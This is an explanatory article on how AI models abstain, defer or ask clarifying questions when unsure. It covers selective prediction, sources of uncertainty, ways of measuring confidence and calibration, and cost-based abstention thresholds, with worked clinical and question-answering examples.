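# Abstention and clarifying questions when an AI model is unsure of its answer

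## What a model can do when it is unsure

In machine learning, abstention means that a model gives no answer because its answer is too likely to be wrong or because the question, as worded, has no answer. A model can also avoid a wrong answer by asking the user for missing information or passing the case to a person. Researchers have studied all three behaviours in classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, and in large language models, which produce free text. The behaviours are meant to help users make better decisions by reducing the model's wrong answers, but whether they do depends on the users as well as the model and needs separate evidence.

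A hospital example shows a model's options when it is unsure. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that scores each cause from 0 to 100 based on a patient's chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. The threshold for a positive diagnosis is 50. Suppose a new patient's pneumonia score is 54.

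The system could answer "pneumonia" without stating any doubt. It could answer but state its doubt, by showing the score of 54 and noting that this is close to the cutoff. It could abstain and show nothing for pneumonia. Before answering, it could ask the clinician a clarifying question to get information missing from the request, such as whether the patient has had a fever. This helps only if the model can use the reply. A classifier with fixed inputs usually cannot, so clarifying questions are mostly for language models. Or the system could defer, which means abstaining and handing the decision to a named person. When the system deferred in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the screen read "the model defers to you" and still showed any scores the system had not withheld.

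Abstention and deferral look much alike at the bedside, because a clinician is there either way. The difference is clearer when no one is already there to take over. A sorting machine that rejects a smudged address has abstained, but it has deferred only if a clerk has the job of reading the rejects. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines the difference mathematically. An abstaining model returns nothing, whereas a deferring system returns the expert's prediction, so the expert's mistakes and the cost of the expert's time count towards the system's performance.

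Researchers use the word "abstention" in different senses. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats it as a spectrum on which a hedged answer is a partial abstention. Work on classifiers mostly reserves the word for cases where the model gives no output, and this narrower sense is more useful for counting errors. Refusing a request because it is harmful differs from abstaining because of uncertainty, since a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may have the right answer and high confidence in it. However, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two small models, the internal representations of unanswerable questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values are partly shared and partly distinct.

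### Coverage and selective risk

The standard formal model of abstention is the selective predictor, which pairs a predictor with a rule that decides case by case whether to show its output. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write it as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function. The system shows f(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. Designers usually build g from a confidence score for each output, which should rise with the chance that the output is correct, and a threshold below which the model does not answer.

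Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, or E[g(X)]. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, selective risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] divided by coverage.

Suppose a model says whether each of ten patients has pneumonia and gives its confidence in each answer. The confidences are 98, 95, 93, 90, 86, 81, 74, 66, 60 and 55 per cent, and the model is wrong about the patients at 86, 66 and 55 per cent.

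| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 1 |
| 88% | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

A threshold of 70% halves the error rate but also withholds one correct answer, which had 60% confidence. Removing the remaining error, which had 86% confidence, requires a threshold so high that the model abstains on six patients, including three it was right about. Withholding correct and useful answers is called over-abstention. A selective risk of zero doesn't show whether this has happened, so selective risk needs to be reported with coverage.

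The example also shows the difference between two properties of a confidence score, calibration and ranking. A score is calibrated when stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The ten confidences average about 80% and the model is right seven times in ten, so it is overconfident by about ten points. Subtracting ten points from every score would correct the average without changing the order of the patients, and a 60% threshold would then select the same seven patients that the 70% threshold selected before. A model that gave all ten patients 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this group but useless for choosing among them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constant predictors in general. Selection therefore needs a good ranking, and a clinician who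 reads the number itself also needs it to be calibrated.

### Where the doubt comes from

A low score has several possible causes, and they call for different responses.

A model may be unsure because the request is ambiguous or incomplete. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The user knows which film they mean, so the model can resolve the ambiguity with one short question.

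Clarifying questions help less when the model lacks a fact, because a user who asks for a fact usually can't supply it. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) measured the most that a clarifying question could improve accuracy. They took 1,832 real Google searches from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators have written out the possible readings of each question; 58.5% of the searches were ambiguous. They replaced each ambiguous question with the intended reading, as though the model had asked a perfect question and received a perfect reply. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now dated, so the difference between their gains matters more than their accuracy levels. Ambiguous wording accounted for almost none of Qwen3-8B's errors. Baan and colleagues attribute this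 to missing facts, and add that models may favour one familiar reading so strongly that they ignore the specification. When a fact is missing, it helps to look it up or defer to someone who has it.

Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers that the world allows from those that a particular model can produce, and derive a simple rule from the second set. A model should abstain if it can produce no valid answer, answer if it can produce one, and ask a clarifying question if it can produce several. The same question can therefore call for different responses from different models. The rule is weakest when a model can produce only one answer. A model with information about only the 2016 film will name Scarlett Johansson, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning. A model might also detect that a second film exists without being able to name its cast, and in that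 case a question, or at least a stated assumption, would serve the user better. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their set leaves out such readings.

Some outcomes are inherently random. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further context or training data can improve on a forecast of 50%. A model that states this uncertainty has given as good an answer as possible. Medical cases are seldom so clear. Two patients may have identical recorded data but different diseases, and more training examples of the same sort will not tell them apart. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that the data may lack a relevant feature. The useful response is then a new measurement, such as another blood test. The model cannot supply that information itself or get it by asking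 the user to clarify the wording of the request.

Finally, the case may be unlike anything in the training data. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the example of a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. Broken sensors and a move to a new hospital also produce unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention on such cases novelty rejection. They distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, which covers regions where the model cannot recover the true relation between inputs and labels. A common confidence score reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between two labels, so a bizarre case can score high if it lies very far from that boundary. Detecting it requires a separate check of how closely the input resembles the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health-care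 system that uses such a check to withhold predictions for patients younger than those in its training set. Abstention or deferral is the natural response to unfamiliar cases, since the model has no sound basis even for estimating its uncertainty.

Much of the literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information. Lin and colleagues classify ambiguous requests as aleatoric and pair them with clarification, while pairing epistemic uncertainty with retrieval or deferral. They note that a method that combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number cannot by itself identify the right response.

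Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, doubt that uncertainty can be sorted into reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) kinds. Uncertainty about an underspecified question seems irreducible when a system must answer at once, but the system can reduce it if it is allowed to ask for clarification. The definitions also conflict. Suppose a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no problem down to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain. Separate estimates also help little in practice, since Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two kinds of estimate had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. When choosing a response, it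 is therefore more useful to ask who or what could supply the missing information.

### The reject option since 1957

Abstention, which became known as the reject option, is older than most of machine learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated the reading of printed characters blurred by worn type or device noise as a statistical decision problem, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections.

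For decades afterwards, researchers mostly added reject mechanisms to one learning method at a time. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what any method could achieve if it were allowed no errors. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule is among a finite list of candidates, a classifier can keep every candidate that fits the training data and answer only where all of them agree. It never errs, and the share of cases it must reject shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite list, that share is not guaranteed to shrink. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which a classifier that must never err has to reject everything.

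Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for a rule for when to answer that keeps errors on the answered questions within that rate with high probability. Medicine was an obvious application, but in 2021 Kompa and colleagues observed that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. By 2024 there was enough work on abstention in language models for Wen and colleagues to survey it.

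### The person who receives no answer

Abstention is appealing in medicine partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Clinicians cannot follow a wrong score they never see, so withholding doubtful scores ought to help.

Researchers have usually estimated the benefit of abstention by simulation. They collect the model's outputs and people's unaided decisions on the same cases, then count the model's decision wherever it answers and the person's wherever it abstains. This assumes that a person who is told "no answer" decides as if there had been no AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found this assumption in most earlier work, and Jabbour and colleagues say the same of typical evaluations. It is a strong assumption, because the message itself tells the person that the case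 is hard, which might prompt extra care. A hurried reader might also take the lack of an answer about pneumonia to mean that there is none.

In the ten-patient example, the benefit of abstaining depends on how the clinician reacts to the message. With the threshold at 70%, the model answers seven cases, gets one wrong, and leaves three to the clinician. If the clinician accepts the model's seven answers and judges two of the other three correctly, as when working alone, there are two errors in total, compared with three for the model by itself. If the message unsettles the clinician enough that they get one more of those three wrong, the total is again three, and abstaining has not reduced errors. The selective risk is 14% in both cases.

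## Where a confidence score comes from and how well it predicts errors

Abstention can help only if the system withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, and it uses confidence scores to choose them. A designer can take the score from the probabilities a model computes as it generates an answer, ask the model to state its confidence, compare repeated answers to the same question, compare several separately trained models, or train a small classifier to read the model's internal activations. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and each misses some kinds of error.

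### Class and token probabilities

A classifier computes a raw value for every label and converts these values into probabilities that sum to one. The usual confidence score is the highest probability. It requires no extra computation, but it can be high even for an unfamiliar input.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. On a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, this probability works much like a classifier's score. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the chosen label's probability by the total for all permitted labels, so that probability assigned to irrelevant tokens does not distort the score.

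A model splits its probability among different wordings of the same free-text answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each wording has a lower probability than the meaning they share. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total probability of only 0.35. Researchers often average the log-probabilities to remove the effect of length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

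A self-check avoids both problems. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15 give a score of 0.80. Xie and colleagues use this method for open-ended questions. It requires one extra token and access to token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide.

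### Confidence in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which works with any model and takes a single run. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer, and explain in the prompt that 25 means a random guess among four options. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) have the model choose from ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

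The model generates its confidence score as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the score matches how often the model is right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high scores as right ones, and a threshold cannot separate answers that share a score.

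*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models tuned for conversation are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer when the user supplies it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency asks the model the question several times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence score. It suits numerical and multiple-choice answers but not free text, where two answers with the same meaning may share few words.

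Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model usually makes that judgement. The system then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of the probability that falls in group C. Suppose a user asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, but Farquhar and colleagues observed a model sometimes naming G12D instead. Ten answers might fall into these groups:

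| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings would score 2.30 even if they all meant G12C. Entropy also uses more of the data than self-consistency. If the other four answers had named four different proteins, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but entropy would rise to 1.23.

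The table counts answers. The full method weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting performs similarly, so the method also works when only a model's text is available.

Grouping can separate correct answers that differ only in detail. If two of the six correct answers had said only "KRAS", the strict test would put them in their own group, because "KRAS G12C" implies "KRAS" but not the reverse. The entropy would rise to 1.28 even though all six answers were still correct. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which the system separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the implication test with distances between embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found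 that the two approaches came about equally close to a human rater's groups, though neither matched them fully.

A more serious limit is that agreement only detects errors that vary from one sample to the next. A model that learned a false fact from its training data may name G12D ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, and each answer takes a lot of computation if the model writes out long reasoning first.

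### Ensembles and probes

Repeated samples from one model show only how much that model's answers vary. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points, so its members can also differ in what they learned. The confidence score is their average probability for the chosen label or a measure of their disagreement. An ensemble of five needs five training runs and five computations per case, and its members can still share errors that come from their common data. *Semantic Uncertainty* calls the cost of training several large language models "often prohibitive". For smaller networks, Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) instead combines predictions from snapshots saved during a single training run.

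A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The developer collects answers labelled right or wrong and trains the probe to predict the label. Scoring a new answer then takes almost no extra compute, but the method requires labels and access to the model's internals. It also works less well when new questions differ from the training questions. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when they trained it on one dataset and used it on another. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so they can estimate the entropy without drawing ten samples for each new question. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe is likely to miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

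### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers use different measures for a score's calibration and its discrimination, which is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

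ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

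An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

Of the ten pneumonia predictions described earlier, seven were right and three were wrong, and the wrong ones had confidence scores of 86, 66 and 55%. This gives 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 17 of these pairs, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. The Brier score is 0.176. ECE is 9.8 percentage points with two bins (50–75% and 75–100%) but 19.8 points with bins ten points wide. This example is very small, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins, and they prefer the Brier score for that reason.

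A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right and always states 80%, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. With a threshold of 80% or lower, users see all 20 errors, and with any higher threshold they see no answers. A model that gave 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would withhold every wrong answer and no right ones.

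A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which looks good. In general, a model that is right with frequency p and always states p scores p(1 − p), so more accurate models get better Brier scores even if their confidence carries no information about individual answers. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score to catch such cases.

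### Recalibration

Developers can correct a miscalibrated score with held-out data, meaning labelled cases that the model did not train on. They fit a function that maps the model's confidence to its measured accuracy on these cases. If answers scored at 70, 80 and 90% are right 50, 60 and 75% of the time, the function replaces each score with the matching accuracy.

A hospital may want to show only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right. If it applies a 75% threshold to the raw scores, it will show answers scored at 80%, which are right only 60% of the time. After recalibration, the same threshold admits only answers with a raw score of 90%. The hospital could select the same answers without recalibration by raising the threshold on the raw scores to 90%.

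This holds for any strictly increasing correction, because it keeps the cases in the same order, as subtracting ten points did in the pneumonia example. AUROC and the attainable combinations of coverage and selective risk therefore stay the same. Recalibration makes the score easier to interpret and shows which score corresponds to a given error rate, but it cannot rank a wrong answer below a right one that had a lower score. Rabanser likewise concludes from an analysis of selective classifiers that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

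Some corrections change how cases rank by confidence. A correction that gives a range of scores the same value creates ties, and one that treats different hospitals or question types separately can move one case above another. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides a classifier's raw values by a constant before converting them to probabilities, preserves the ranking with two labels but not always with more. For example, dividing by 2 lowers the top probability of a case with 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 to 0.48, but leaves that of a case with 0.51, 0.49 and 0 at about 0.50, so the second case now ranks higher.

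The held-out cases also have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. A correction fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another where the disease is rarer or the scanners differ.

### Which scores predict errors best

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors best. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.698 for a self-check, 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a probe. They noted that the self-check seemed to improve with model size.

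Stated confidence predicts errors better in more recent models that reason before answering. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement among answers (self-consistency) and the plain average of the two, and varied the number of answers per question. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

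| Tasks | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 | Both, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science and engineering | 73.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities, law and business | 68.5 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two answers predicted errors better than either score alone over eight. Two answers either match or don't, so agreement leaves many cases tied, and stated confidence helps to separate them. Some results were weaker than the averages. On law questions, stated confidence from one answer had an AUROC of 57.4, not much better than chance. The tasks had short answers that a program could match exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how stated confidence compares with semantic entropy on free text.

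Token probabilities are competitive with other confidence scores where they are available. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks, using label probabilities for classification and the Yes/No self-check for the rest, and found average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810. These results can't be compared closely with those of Del and colleagues because the questions and models differ. An AUROC of 0.80 is typical of the good results in both studies. At that level, if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one gets the higher confidence score about a fifth of the time.

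### What later training does to calibration

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually tune it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, and they train many models further on problems with checkable answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report that in more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always close to calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. They measured confidence by drawing 50 answers per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. They propose that this calibration results from minimizing the training loss. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting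 some probability away from them, and training should make such an easy improvement. This requires the model to represent how likely each kind of answer is before it starts writing.

Preference training removes that incentive because it rewards preferred answers rather than accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points to reward models as another cause, because they often give higher scores to confident answers during training, whether or not those answers are correct.

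Further reinforcement learning does not always make a model's confidence scores worse. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. Reinforcement learning and DPO reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.135 and 0.117, respectively, which they attribute to higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. AUROC stayed near its starting value of 0.806, at 0.809 and 0.785. Fine-tuning on example answers, including correct ones the model had generated itself, cut ECE to 0.034 and raised AUROC to 0.879. It also made the scores more useful for deciding which questions needed a document search. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions searched from 2% to 84% in the fine-tuned model, but only from 25% to 31% in the original, because the original's scores lay near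 0 or 1.

The evidence on how reasoning affects calibration looks contradictory. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers only. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with correctness rewards alone, and its ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 34.4 to 31.5 points, but rose on general questions, from 46.9 to 51.5. But when Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. One reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was less accurate than its counterpart on a set of factual questions (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC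 (0.721 against 0.643).

These results are compatible because rewarding correctness and reasoning have different effects. The reward gives a model no reason to preserve doubt, while reasoning can bring up alternatives and failed checks before the model states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and got worse when they removed this exploration. The non-reasoning models in their comparison were also instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show that reasoning models are better calibrated than base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning worsened the calibration of agreement scores on mathematics. Base models became underconfident because the most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

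Developers can also reward calibration directly. One method gives each answer a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 90% scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this reward brought ECE down to 14.5 points on mathematics and 31.2 on general questions. The method works poorly for teaching low confidence to a model that almost never states it, because training only adjusts values the model produces. Fine-tuning the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence values reduced ECE further, to 8.6 and 18.2 points. Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together pushes an overconfident model in conflicting directions. They rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which cut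 ECE from 43.5 to 12.8 points while matching the accuracy of ordinary training.

### How far to trust a stated confidence

Larger commercial models give more useful confidence scores than the small open ones, though not uniformly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The last column of the table gives the p(1 − p) score each model would have got by giving its overall accuracy, p, as its confidence in every answer.

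| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top two models tied on the Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the less accurate of the two, so more of its result came from its confidence scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by giving every answer the same confidence score. Flash-Lite was among the newer models tested, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration. Within each generation, the larger model did better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

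The human result comes from one person with internet access and a minute per question, so it is only a rough reference point. The questions were also few and chosen to expose particular weaknesses. The multiple-choice format may make the scores look better than they would on open questions. Yoon and colleagues noticed that some models stated 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when it wasn't, and an open question would not provide that clue.

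Stated confidence also falls less than accuracy when questions get harder. Wang and colleagues compared two mathematics benchmarks using a model trained with the calibration reward. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder benchmark, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A stated confidence of 90% can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy on different kinds of question. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, recommend validating a model's stated confidence, for example against held-out expert labels, before using it to defer cases. Whether a model acts on its own low confidence and which cut-off to use are separate questions.

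### What a single number leaves out

Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) object in *CHASE*, as Lin and colleagues do, that a single score does not show why a case is doubtful. The CHASE system compares rival explanations instead. Its task is to judge from video whether a thin neck still joins two vesicles (cell-sized bubbles of lipid) when the neck may be out of view. One part of the system predicts the next frame assuming the vesicles are joined, and another predicts it assuming they are separate. The system answers if one prediction is clearly better and abstains if they are about equally good.

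On simulated videos at 80% coverage, this system and an ensemble had almost the same selective risk, 3.80% and 3.82%. But the share of abstentions that fell on truly ambiguous videos was 4 percentage points higher for the system with rival explanations than for the ensemble. The gap grew to 28 points when the researchers trained both systems with labels that marked the ambiguous videos. Selective risk alone does not show this difference. However, the simulator defined which videos were ambiguous, and the test on real vesicles had only 11 cases.

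Zhang and Fu suggest that a language-model system that drafts clinical guidelines should instead report two numbers, one for the certainty of the medical evidence and one for the model's confidence in its reading of that evidence. When the model is very confident that it has correctly read a set of weak trials, it should report that the evidence has low certainty. It should send a case to a person only when its confidence in its reading is low. Zhang and Fu have not tested this proposal.

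One number can still be enough to decide whether to show an answer, since that decision depends mainly on the chance of error and how serious an error would be. Deciding what to do next also requires knowing why the model is unsure, and repeated sampling gives some information about this if the system keeps the groups of answers as well as the entropy. Suppose a model is asked ten times who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, and answers Sterling Holloway five times and Scarlett Johansson five times. Asked ten times which mutation sotorasib targets, it answers G12C five times and G12D five times. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but a user who sees the groups can say which film they meant and probably can't say which mutation is correct.

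## Setting the threshold below which a model stays silent

A confidence score ranks a model's answers, but someone still has to decide how low a score must be before the model abstains. The decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Chow turned that comparison into a rule in a 1970 paper, and the rule is still the usual starting point.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If an answer is right with probability p, showing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while withholding it costs c for certain. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < c, which is the same as

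p > 1 − c

If an abstention is a quarter as bad as an error, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) state the rule for any number of labels. The model should abstain if its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less, where c is the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. Like most researchers, they assume that c is below 0.5. With two labels, the more probable one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a higher c the model would never have a reason to abstain.

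The penalty c for abstaining has to account for everything that follows an abstention, including delay, a clinician's time and the mistakes of whoever decides instead. Using the same value of c for all cases is a simplification.

Take 1,000 cases. The model has a confidence of 0.95 in 500 of them, 0.80 in 300 and 0.55 in 200, and these confidences are accurate. Answering would then produce 25, 60 and 90 errors in the three groups. With c = 0.25, the possible policies cost:

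| Policy | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Answer above 0.75 | 85 | 200 | 135 |
| Answer only the top group | 25 | 500 | 150 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |

Chow's rule gives the policy with the lowest loss. The model answers the middle group, because answering incurs a loss of 60 and withholding would incur 75. It withholds its answers for the bottom group, where answering would incur a loss of 90 and withholding incurs 50.

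If the model is overconfident about the middle group and is right only 65% of the time there, that group produces 105 errors, and answering above 0.75 gives a total penalty of 25 + 105 + 50 = 180. Staying silent on the middle group would have reduced the total to 150. The three groups are still in the right order, so recalibration would solve the problem by moving the middle group's score to 0.65, below the threshold.

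Miscalibration changes the decision only when it moves a case across the threshold. If the top group were right 85% of the time instead of 95%, the model would make more errors, but answering would still have a lower expected loss than abstaining. Charoenphakdee and colleagues make the same point with c = 0.2, where a label probability known to exceed 0.8 leads to the same decision whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A developer with few labelled cases should therefore check the model's accuracy near the threshold first.

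### The same rule as a test score

A test can create the same trade-off with points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating t in the instructions. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The scoring rule is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c.

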